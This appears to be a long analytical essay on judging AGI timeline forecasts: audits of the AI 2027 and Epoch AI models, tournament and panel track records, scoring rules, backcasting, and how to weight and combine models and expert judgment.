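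Lifland accepted that the summary should have given the shrinking doubling times more prominence, but said the team had mentioned them in a note to the scenario and had not tried to hide them. More tests would have taken much longer, and he thought they would have led to similar conclusions about how plausible a superhuman coder by 2027 was. Johnson disagreed, because his own tests showed that the result depended on the two sources of acceleration. The AI Futures Project says that anyone who is very confident that doubling times won't shrink should consider a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 much less likely. Including a statement like that in a summary is more useful than giving the median alone, because readers can then see which belief the date depends on.

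It can be hard to tell which assumption is decisive. Nostalgebraist singled out Cotra's assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, but a commenter discussing that critique pointed out that raising the limit on hardware by about three powers of ten increased the probability of transformative AI from 34% to 52%, and raising it by four more increased the probability to 78%, the model's figure for 2100. Both increases work out to about six percentage points per power of ten, as one would expect from a model that spreads its probability over some twenty powers of ten of required compute. The result therefore depended on the spread of the anchors as well as the limit on hardware.

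### Other people's inputs in Epoch AI's model

An audit can also use inputs from people who disagree with the modeller. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on existential risk with 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term questions, and 89 experts. Some of the questions were about quantities that the Direct Approach uses as inputs. Rose Hadshar and the institute put the answers into Epoch AI's interactive version of that model and left its other inputs unchanged.

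| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of ten gained from algorithms per year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth of that cost | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2070, from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
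| Probability by 2070, stated directly | Not asked | 3.75% | 16% |

The model draws new random values each time it runs, so the results are averages of five runs. The default median differs a little from the 2033 reported in Epoch AI's original article because inputs and random draws vary between versions.

Growth in spending explained more of the difference than any other input, closely followed by growth in algorithmic efficiency. The cost of the largest training run would rise about 12,000-fold in twenty years at 60% a year if nothing limited it, but less than sixfold at 9%. Some tournament teams thought training costs had been stuck near $10 million for several years, or that a shortage of text would keep models small. Others expected competition between rich companies to push spending up. The tournament closed in October 2022, and Epoch AI used research published later.

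The comparison is imperfect. The question about algorithms concerned the efficiency of image classifiers, while the model also covers language. Epoch AI's ranges are 80% intervals, while the tournament forecasters' ranges run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th. The forecasters' ranges are still much narrower, which suggests that the forecasters were either better informed or overconfident. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports fast growth in the years up to 2025, which favours overconfidence as the explanation.

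Different inputs for spending and algorithms explain only part of the disagreement between the model and the forecasters. Using the superforecasters' inputs lowers the model's probability for 2070 from 76% to 53%, but their own direct forecast was 3.75%. The change in inputs divides the odds by 2.8, leaving a further factor of 29 that the inputs don't explain. For the experts, the two factors are 1.7 and about 10.

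The rest could have several causes. The forecasters may think that AGI needs more compute than Epoch AI assumed, which is an input the tournament didn't ask about. They may doubt that an AI whose writing passes for a scientist's can do science, in which case they reject the structure of Epoch AI's model. They may also have been forecasting a different event, because the survey defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, and AI might do all scientific work without raising output that much. Finally, people who answer two questions months apart may give inconsistent answers.

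To separate these explanations, an organiser could ask the same people for every input to the model, show them the resulting date, and ask which step they reject. Those who change an input disagree about the numbers, while those who keep every input but still reject the date have to name a missing cause, a wrong equation or a different target. Until someone asks, the 2065 median is the output of Epoch AI's model with two groups of borrowed numbers, and can't be quoted as the superforecasters' forecast.

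### One growth factor in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 corrected many of the faults that titotal and Johnson had found, but kept the assumption about doublings in a new form. Each doubling of the time horizon needs some increase in effective compute, measured in powers of ten, and the model's *doubling difficulty growth factor* is the ratio of that increase to the one needed for the previous doubling. A factor of 1 gives steady exponential growth with effective compute. At 0.92, Lifland's central estimate, each doubling needs an increase 8% smaller than the last.

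According to METR's note on Kwa's smaller model, changing this factor alone can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. One reader who set it to 1 and left the other inputs unchanged got 2042. No experiment has measured the factor, and the choice between 0.92 and 1 rests mostly on the arguments about infinite horizons and long-task skills. A government that uses the model's 2028 date is therefore relying more on those arguments than on any figure for chips or spending.

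Kwa's own model has no such factor. He varied one parameter at a time, drawing the others at random from their ranges, and recorded the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research. Two parameters had large effects: β, which sets how fast software improvements get harder, and 1/v, which sets how slowly automation rises as effective compute grows. The others had modest effects. Even labour's share of the returns to research hardly mattered, because automation expands labour while developers buy more chips, so progress continues with either weighting.

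In the earlier hand calculation for Kwa's model, the date depends heavily on v. With 1/v at 2.85, the wait was just under six years. Across Kwa's range for 1/v, from 1.5 to 4.2, the wait grows from 3.1 to 8.7 years, which moves the date from early 2029 to autumn 2034. Lowering today's automated share from 50% to 25%, with 1/v at 2.85, only lengthens the wait from 5.1 to 6.3 years.

These ranges are much narrower than 2028 to 2049 because Kwa removed the most sensitive parameter by ruling out growth that accelerates on its own. He hasn't shown that anyone knows more about the future. He prefers to rely on how much AI speeds up real work, which he thinks researchers can estimate more precisely than a time horizon. That is a good reason to prefer his structure, but a reader who finds the argument for infinite horizons convincing will still think his dates are too late and his range too narrow.

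Kwa infers from experiments with his own model and the AI Futures Model that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. In his tests, β = 0.9 still gives 2034, and raising 1/v alone delays the date to 2036 only if it exceeds 3.6. At that value, going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 37-fold gain in effective compute. A date after 2036 would require both a high β and a high 1/v. The upper limits for β and 1/v and the assumed growth of compute are judgments, so the claim holds only for people who accept them.

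The same tests indicate which measurements would narrow the dates most. For v, Kwa suggests repeating studies of AI's effect on productivity over several years, counting how many kinds of task AI takes over each year, and testing older models on the tasks people now give to newer ones. Getting better figures for labour's share of research would take at least as much effort and barely change his median.

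## Checking models and forecasts against events

The studies Kwa suggests would narrow the range of a timeline model's inputs, while events can show that the whole analysis is wrong. The decisive event, the arrival of AGI, hasn't happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, face the same difficulty with forecasts of catastrophe, a subject with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked specialists what the field should study, and ways to validate partly unresolved forecasts ranked among the highest priorities. For now, researchers can check only what models and panels predict about the years before AGI.

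### What an early prediction can test

Analysis B, with required effective compute R = 33, predicted that effective compute would rise from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸·² operations within a year. If records confirm this, the analyst can put more trust in the growth rate. But the result would not be evidence about R, because an analyst who uses the same growth rate but sets R at 39, and so expects AGI in ten years instead of five, also predicts 10²⁸·². An early result helps us choose between two dates only if the analyses behind them predicted different results.

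To test R, the two analysts would have to predict what AI systems will be able to do at a level of effective compute that developers will soon reach. The first might expect systems at 10²⁹ to finish most week-long programming projects, while the second might expect them to finish almost none. Panel organisers can similarly look for near-term questions on which people who forecast early AGI disagree with those who forecast late AGI.

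The passing of time is also a test, though a weak one. Epoch AI's Direct Approach gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, but that is hardly a reason to prefer a sceptic who might have put the chance at zero, because the Direct Approach had also given a 90% chance to that outcome.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

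Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so values closer to zero are better.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event doesn't |
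|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | −3.91 | −0.02 |

Like the logarithmic score, the Brier score rewards honesty. The two differ mainly in how heavily they penalize forecasters who were nearly certain and wrong. If an event happens, a forecaster who had said 0.2% instead of 2% has a Brier score of 0.996 instead of 0.96, which is hardly worse. The logarithmic score falls from −3.9 to −6.2, and it is minus infinity for a forecaster who had said 0%.

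A forecaster's score means little alone because some questions are much easier than others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. We can therefore compare only forecasters who answered the same questions, and the differences may be small. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, report a contest in which superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points, which is about the difference between saying 70% and 67% for an event that happens.

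### Weighing one analysis against another

Suppose a timeline model gives a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a certain test this year, a panel gives 40%, and a system passes. The likelihood ratio is the probability that one analysis gave to the outcome, divided by the probability that the other gave:

0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75

The result favours the model 1.75 to 1, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should now give the model a probability of 64%. If no system had passed, the ratio would have been 0.3/0.6, favouring the panel 2 to 1. The logarithmic scores contain the same information, since the gap between −0.36 and −0.92 is the logarithm of 1.75.

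Ratios from independent events multiply. If five such events all happen, the combined ratio is 1.75⁵, or about 16 to 1. A reader who started with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the panel would end with odds of about 4 to 1 in favor of the model. If only three of the five happen, the combined ratio is 1.75³ × 0.5², or about 1.3 to 1, which is almost no evidence either way.

AI results are rarely independent, because one improvement in training can raise scores on many tests at once. If the five tests were so similar that a system would pass either all of them or none, the five passes would count as one event and the ratio would stay at 1.75. For a case in between, suppose that after a system passes the first test, the probability of each further pass is 90% according to the model and 80% according to the panel. The ratio is then 1.75 × (0.9/0.8)⁴, or 2.8 to 1. To calculate this, organisers have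 to collect these conditional probabilities from both the model and the panel before the results come in, which they seldom do.

### The record of panels

The 2022 tournament whose answers Hadshar put into Epoch AI's model is the best test of panels so far. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had come due. On four of them, AI did much better than most participants had expected.

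| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

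Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. That figure is far too high, because all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models. A cautious reader might count them as little more than one event and use a ratio of three or four. Both groups also did badly, since even the experts gave these outcomes an average probability of only 24.6%.

The participants overestimated progress in two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year were at least 30 times too high. A reader therefore can't correct a panel's AI dates by assuming that panels always underestimate progress.

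The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule, partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

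Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to what participants believed about catastrophes by 2100, so a reader can't use it to decide whose long-run views to adopt. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that someone may be well calibrated on short, precise questions but poorly calibrated on AGI. They cite a review of 95 older AI predictions in which the experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or those in predictions that had already failed.

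Newer panels have also underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. But as a reader commented, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and the experts' 2026 forecast implied about two. The forecast clearly missed on the question as the institute asked it, but three extra problems are weak evidence that AI research is five years ahead of what the experts expected.

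In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the best time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The best was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos before the survey closed, so the public's median was already too low. Doubling 1.5 hours every seven months until December, which was METR's original long-run trend, gives the experts' figure. Doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours.

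The same experts gave 2030 as their median year for a horizon of eight hours. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so the two medians imply that each doubling after 2026 would take at least 29 months. The medians may come from different people, and some panelists may have had a reason to expect such a slowdown. But an organiser who notices the slowdown can ask the panelists about it without waiting for 2030.

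### The record of models

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its time-horizon model started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and assumed a first doubling time of 4.5 months. In August, GPT-5 reached 26 minutes. Counted from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the 15-minute horizon, this increase implied a doubling time of seven months, in line with the long-run trend. The group also counted from the model's publication and got about four months, but it allowed only 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August. The correct interval is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months.

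The next result of this kind showed that one new system is too little evidence to choose between such rates. The table extends the model's two main curves from April 2025, without counting AI's help with research.

| Date | Constant doubling time of 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 1.9 hours | 2.4 hours |
| April 2027 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| April 2028 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |

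METR's estimate for Claude Mythos in May 2026 was 3.1 hours, above both curves and far above the 0.9 hours that a seven-month doubling time would have given. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough. Still, the first year of evidence supports the fast pace that *AI 2027* assumed. It is little help with the more important question of whether doubling times shrink, because the two curves differed by a factor of only 1.3 in May 2026. They separate clearly in 2027, at horizons too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably.

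Before crediting a model with a successful prediction, a reader should also check that the model produced it. In spring 2025, Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo presented new OpenAI results as early support for *AI 2027*, though Kokotajlo said it was "way too early to call". They compared the results with the published graph, which Lifland had drawn separately from the simulation. titotal objected that a match with this graph was not evidence for the model. The AI Futures Project replied that its typical simulation runs gave shorter horizons for 2025, so comparing the new results with those runs would have made them look like stronger evidence for short timelines. Even if that is right, testing the model requires comparing the results with actual simulation runs.

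Two models based on computing power, Cotra's model and Davidson's takeoff model, also appear to have predicted AI too late, as most panels did, though no one can be sure until AI arrives. Davidson's model gave a median of about 2040 with its original settings, and gives about 2030 when its inputs for computing power and algorithms are corrected. A ten-year error is large for a forecast made in 2023. The correction left the equations unchanged, so at least part of the error came from the inputs.

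Extrapolation has succeeded at least once. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount, correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Unlike AGI forecasters, they had a single scale that rated both people and programs, and a clear threshold in the champion's rating.

A trend can also keep matching new data because people work to continue it. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, who described his law about computer chips as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep pace with it. If AI companies come to treat a doubling time as a target, the trend may predict well for as long as they can afford to meet it. Its past accuracy would then be of little use to a planner trying to judge what happens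 when money or chips run short.

### Tracing an error to its source

When Davidson's model gave too late a date, analysts could compare its assumed growth rates with records of actual training runs and replace the wrong ones. The rest of the model then produced a new date. The same method works for a forecast that includes some calculation. Kokotajlo disagreed with Ted Sanders's analysis of transformative AI and found in it an assumption that running such an AI would take eight to ten orders of magnitude more computation than running GPT-4. He thought this was far too high. The two men then knew which number they disagreed about, and Sanders could defend it or change it.

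We can't correct an assumption behind the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad and recalculate the result. In the same tournament, they expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by only 6% to 11% a year, which may help explain the 2.3%, but no equation connects the two forecasts. Some participants may have expected slow growth in spending, while others may have thought that language models could never write proofs however much companies spent. Even if spending had been the only mistake, we couldn't calculate what the forecast should have been.

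Panelists' written reasons narrow the possibilities, though people may give the same number for opposite reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2025 survey, some panelists attributed high company valuations and rapid data-centre construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue. A forecast of many new data centres by 2030 could come true without settling that dispute.

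Changes in an elicited forecast are equally hard to trace. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) follows individual forecasters because a group's average can change when its membership does, even if nobody changes their mind. Survey organisers can learn more by recording when each person answered. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that was open when OpenAI announced its o3 model, so the organisers could compare answers from before and after the announcement. Such a comparison can suggest how much the news affected people's forecasts, but it doesn't show which of their beliefs changed.

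Although errors in a model with 33 parameters can be traced, a modeller can repair a failed prediction in many ways and may choose the one that keeps a favourite date. If Davidson's median was too late, the model could have assumed too little growth in the inputs or too high a requirement for AGI, and changing either assumption would have moved the date. The growth diagnosis is convincing because Epoch AI had measured growth separately. Nobody has measured the requirement, so changing it would only have replaced one guess with another.

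### Running a model backwards

A modeller can test a model without waiting for new events by running a backcast, which starts the equations from a past date, or runs them backwards from the present, and compares the result with what happened. Analysis B has E = 27 now and adds 1.2 powers of ten each year, so it implies that E was 21 five years ago. If records show 22.5, growth has averaged only 0.9 a year, and the analyst has to explain why it should be faster from now on.

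titotal ran the *AI 2027* model backwards because its builders had not. The simulation included a number for how fast research goes with AI's help, where 1 means the speed without it. In 2022 this number came out at about 0.6, as if AI had been holding researchers back. The model also implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic, one of its builders, had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

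The cause was the mistaken geometric mean described earlier, which gave a speed-up of 3.06 instead of 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder. The same distance into the past, the two formulas give

faulty: 1.1² / 3.06 ≈ 0.40

intended: 1 + 0.1² / 0.87 ≈ 1.01

The intended formula can never give a value below 1. The code then averaged the speed of algorithmic research with a fixed value of 1 for computing power, so a speed of 0.40 becomes 0.70. Jurkovic's inputs produced the somewhat lower figure that titotal reported.

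This error also affected the backcast of time horizons. With the faulty formula, the curve with a constant doubling time fitted METR's past data fairly well, and the curve with shrinking doubling times fitted badly. With the corrected formula, the second curve fitted much better and the first one worse. The first curve had fitted fairly well because two mistakes partly cancelled out: it assumed doublings faster than the historical average, but the faulty formula understated the speed of past research and so stretched those doublings over more time.

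The AI Futures Project admits that the good fit after the repair was largely luck, since nobody had tested it before publication. That makes the fit somewhat better evidence than one the modellers had aimed for, but they already knew METR's data when they chose the curve. They also give little weight to systems before GPT-3.5, whose horizons METR measured with a separate set of very short tasks. titotal had complained that the published graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the curve look better. Ignoring a two-second horizon may be reasonable, but with only 11 data points, leaving out two can change which curve seems to fit.

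There were no measurements of the research speed-up to compare with the model. Before seeing the new backcast, six people, including Lifland, Kokotajlo and Jurkovic, estimated how much each past AI system had sped up research. The repaired curve roughly matched their average estimate, so the model now fits what its builders believe about the past, but those beliefs could be wrong.

A model with a perfect backcast can still be wrong about the future. For example, titotal's two accelerating curves fitted the same past data almost equally well but are far apart by 2030. The likelihood ratio between them on that data is close to 1, so we can't use it to choose between them. A backcast is much better at exposing errors, such as a speed-up below 1, than at confirming a date.

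Even exposing errors is difficult for models in which AI speeds up AI research, because AI had automated so little research before 2025. Under the equations in Kwa's note for METR, if AI had automated 10% of research tasks in 2024, it would have multiplied research output by (1/0.9)^0.21, an increase of 2%. The 0.21 is labour's exponent, taken near the middle of his range. Estimates of algorithmic progress are far too imprecise to detect a 2% increase, so a model without any feedback from AI would have matched the past equally well. At 90% automation the increase would be 62%, so evidence that could test the models with feedback will appear only as the automation happens.

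### Formulas and expert judges

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgment for much longer than anyone has forecast AGI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which a simple statistical rule and a trained professional predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would do well at college. The rule did at least as well as the professional in all but one study.

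William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the expert in 6% to 16%. In the rest they did about equally well. The experts' level of experience made little difference.

These findings favour AGI models over panels less than they seem to, because the formulas were fitted to known outcomes and no AGI model can be. A researcher predicting parole violations can take the records of thousands of released prisoners, find which facts about them went with later violations, weight those facts accordingly, and apply the resulting formula to similar prisoners. There are no earlier cases of AGI, so someone has to judge the values of R and the horizon that an automated coder needs. A timeline model is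 therefore closer to expert judgement combined with calculation than to the formulas in these studies.

The research applies better to the parts of a timeline that have repeated cases. New figures for training compute, chip prices and benchmark scores come out every year, so a rule fitted to earlier years can be tested against experts' forecasts for the next. The 2022 tournament allowed this comparison, and the trend rule did at least as well as the individual forecasters. That is a reason to prefer a formula to a panel of experts for forecasting next year's compute, and to ask separately who should estimate the requirement for AGI.

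A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, an advantage that doesn't depend on past cases. Experts' answers vary with their mood or the wording of a question. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey put high-level machine intelligence 17 or 34 years away depending on how the organisers asked about it. A model removes that kind of error from the calculation, but not from the parameters people estimate by judgment, since those estimates can also depend on how the question is asked. A formula also repeats any mistake it contains, and the faulty one in the *AI 2027* simulation affected every run.

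Meehl described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a rule correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema every Friday, and on Friday morning he breaks his leg. The rule has no variable for broken legs, but anyone who hears the news knows he will stay at home. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, would be a similar reason to set aside a trend in computing power. In most fields, experts haven't gained much from being free to overrule the formula. They often had more information than it used, so if they had reliably recognised the real exceptions, they would have outperformed it more often in comparisons between the two.

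AI forecasters have more reason than parole officers to expect exceptions, because a trend in AI can break when a company changes how it trains systems or a government intervenes. But they have no series of past cases to show them which exceptions matter. They can build a small record by writing down each adjustment they make to a model's near-term predictions and the reason for it, then scoring the original and adjusted predictions when the results arrive. Lifland's overall median in April 2025 was later than his models' medians, mostly because he thought the factors they left out would cause more delay than acceleration. The corrections that he and titotal later made to the time-horizon model also moved its forecast later.

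## How much weight each deserves and how to combine them

titotal, a physicist, found many faults in the *AI 2027* timelines model and concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on it. titotal expects a model to have "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data" before anyone relies on its predictions. titotal declined to offer other dates, because precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

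The AI Futures Project replied that nobody can forecast AGI to the standards of physics, but that people still have to make decisions. It argued that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone", where "vibes" means intuition. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. The applicant might put the chance of AGI arriving during the degree at 10% and accept that risk. Someone who refuses to think about AGI in effect assumes that it is far away.

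Lifland also finds titotal's advice hard to apply, because "extreme uncertainty" could mean different things that would call for quite different plans. It could mean spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years, which leaves 1% for the next ten, or giving some weight to the AI company leaders who expect AGI very soon.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a model can improve on intuition and still be too weak to justify an irreversible decision. Nobody has yet proven that the models do improve on intuition. Lifland says his explicit models seem far superior to his earlier, more intuitive estimates, but he is judging his own work, and neither set of estimates can be checked against the actual arrival of AGI yet.

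### When a calculation beats the person behind it

Psychologists have tested both halves of the AI Futures Project's claim on simpler questions. In *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), Donald MacGregor reviewed research on splitting a question into parts, estimating each part and combining the answers. He found the method most useful for very uncertain quantities, and recommended it when people can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole. He also warned that multiplying estimates is risky if they tend to be too high together or too low together. For example, someone might estimate a country's fuel use by multiplying the number of cars by the fuel each car burns. If both guesses are double the true values, the result will be four times the true total. If one guess is double the true value and the other is half, the errors cancel.

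In analysis B, today's effective compute (E) and its yearly growth (g) are easier to estimate than the date of AGI, but the amount that AGI requires (R) may not be. When the standard deviation of R was 3 powers of ten, the standard deviation of the wait was 2.6 years, which is probably better than most people could do by guessing the date. If the standard deviation of R were 10 powers of ten, that of the wait would be 8.4 years, and the calculation might be no better than a guess. An analyst enthusiastic about AI may also set R too low and g too high, and both errors make the estimated date too early.

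In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes studied formulas built from a judge's own opinions. In one of his examples, student judges predicted other students' grades from ten facts about each person. Researchers then fitted a formula to each judge's predictions that weighted the facts roughly as that judge did. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 1 would be perfect. The formulas, built only from those predictions, averaged 0.50 because they applied each judge's opinions the same way every time. A formula that gave all ten facts equal weight did better still, at 0.60.

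This supports using models with many judged parameters, since it shows that a formula can beat the person who supplied its numbers. The equal-weight result suggests that choosing the right causes may matter more than estimating their exact strength. But a formula removes only inconsistency, so if every judge had overrated the same fact, the formulas would have given it too much weight too. Inconsistency accounts for a large share of the error in predictions about many students, but AGI arrives only once, and an error that all the judges share could easily be larger than the error from inconsistency. The research therefore supports a modest form of the AI Futures Project's claim. A model probably helps a forecaster think consistently, but nobody should expect it to correct a mistaken belief about what AGI requires.

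### Discounting a model that may be wrong

A reader who finds a model useful but doubtful needs a way to give it partial weight. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide one in a study of disasters such as an accident at a particle collider. They point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The full probability is

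P(event) = P(sound) × P(event if sound) + P(unsound) × P(event if unsound)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability of disaster is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues say the correction matters little for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. That holds for an argument with a tiny chance of being wrong, and no timeline model deserves so much trust. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. A reader thinks it 40% likely to be sound, and would put the chance at 15% if it were unsound. Then

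0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 15% = 20% + 9% = 29%

The correction can also raise the probability. A reader whose fallback was 60% instead of 15% would arrive at 56%.

"Sound" here means adequate for the purpose. A model might be adequate for showing that AGI could arrive within ten years but useless for choosing between 2029 and 2031. To estimate the chance that a calculation is sound, Ord and colleagues consider its theory, its model and its arithmetic separately. For a timeline, the theory might be that enough effective compute leads to AGI, the model would be the particular equations and parameters, and the arithmetic would be done in code. If a reader gives the theory a 60% chance of being adequate, the model a 75% chance if the theory is adequate, and the code a 90% chance, multiplying these gives about a 40% chance that the calculation is sound.

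The 90% may be too high for code that nobody else has checked. Audits have found errors in about 88% of the working spreadsheets examined, though many errors barely change the result. A fault in the theory is harder to detect. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay supplies additional heat, so his range excluded the true age.

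We can try the rule on the *AI 2027* model. In April 2025, Lifland's time-horizon method gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. With 40% trust and a 15% fallback, a reader would have estimated 31%. After the corrections, the same method gave about 30%. The close match is luck, but the discount would have reduced the effect of errors nobody had yet found.

The rule applies to each year separately, so it also moves the median. If the model gives 50% by 2030 and 80% by 2035, and the fallback gives 15% and 30%, the combined probability is 29% by 2030 and 50% by 2035. The combined median is therefore 2035, five years later than the model's. For years far in the future, almost all of the probability that AGI still hasn't arrived comes from the fallback. If the model gives 98% by 2070 and the fallback 70%, the combined chance of no AGI by then is about 19%, and 18 of those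 19 percentage points come from the fallback.

The fallback therefore needs as much thought as the model, and it is easy to get wrong. It should be the probability a reader would hold after learning that the model was unsound, so it can't be a belief the model has already influenced. Davidson's prior of 8% by 2036 is one candidate because it uses none of the recent evidence about AI systems, but it is probably too low for the same reason.

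### How two modellers adjust their own results

Lifland and Kokotajlo don't state a trust percentage. They start from a model's median and move it by judgment.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Model's median | All-things-considered median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated coder | 2029 | 2030 |
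| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2030 | 2031 |

The rows for Lifland don't show how far he changed his mind about a single event, because the milestones differ. His December figures appear to be for the automated coder, a less demanding milestone than the superhuman coder in his April figures.

In December, Lifland gave a later date than the model did, mainly because he thought it probably contained mistakes he didn't know about. He made a smaller allowance for these than in April because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress, whereas the model assumed that data would improve in step with algorithms. Kokotajlo's intuition favoured an earlier date than his model did, but he thought his intuition was probably wrong and added a year out of caution.

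These adjustments have a mixed record. In April 2025 Lifland gave a later date than the model did, which looked wise once he had corrected the model. But in December both men pushed back the model's results for the automated coder, and by August 2026 their medians were earlier than the results they had pushed back. The August medians are also opinions, and a few adjustments by two colleagues can't show whether adjusting a model's results helps.

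Widening the distribution is a better response to unknown mistakes than moving the median, because moving the median assumes that one knows which way the model is wrong. Both men also widened their distributions somewhat. Lifland moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, while Kokotajlo raised the chance of very early and very late dates and left a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. Both men had already discounted the model in these adjusted forecasts, so applying the 40% rule to the forecasts at full strength would discount the model twice.

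### What Epoch AI's trust weights leave out

In its 2023 review of timelines, Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be "essentially accurate". It scaled the answers to add up to 100%, averaged them across the team, and used them as weights. For the judgment-based forecasts, staff estimated how likely each person or group was to be well calibrated.

| Model | Weight | Probability by 2050 | Probability by 2100 |
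|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | 28% | 11% | 20% |
| Economic doublings between past transformations | 16% | 8% | 21% |
| Whole brain emulation | 3% | 25% | 88% |
| Count of research insights | 3% | 8% | 15% |

The pooled median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgment-based forecasts. Part of this 44-year gap could come from the different pooling methods, because Epoch AI averaged the models' probabilities but used the geometric mean of odds for the judgment-based forecasts.

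Very little of the gap between the two groups comes from the rule used to combine forecasts; most of it comes from the forecasts themselves. With the rounded figures in the table, averaging the probabilities in the model group gives 29% by 2050 and 51% by 2100. The geometric mean of odds gives 24% and 51%, so the median falls just before 2100 under either rule. (Epoch AI got a median of 2089 because it fitted curves to the forecasts.) Averaging the probabilities in the judgment group gives 57% by 2050, the same as Epoch AI's published figure.

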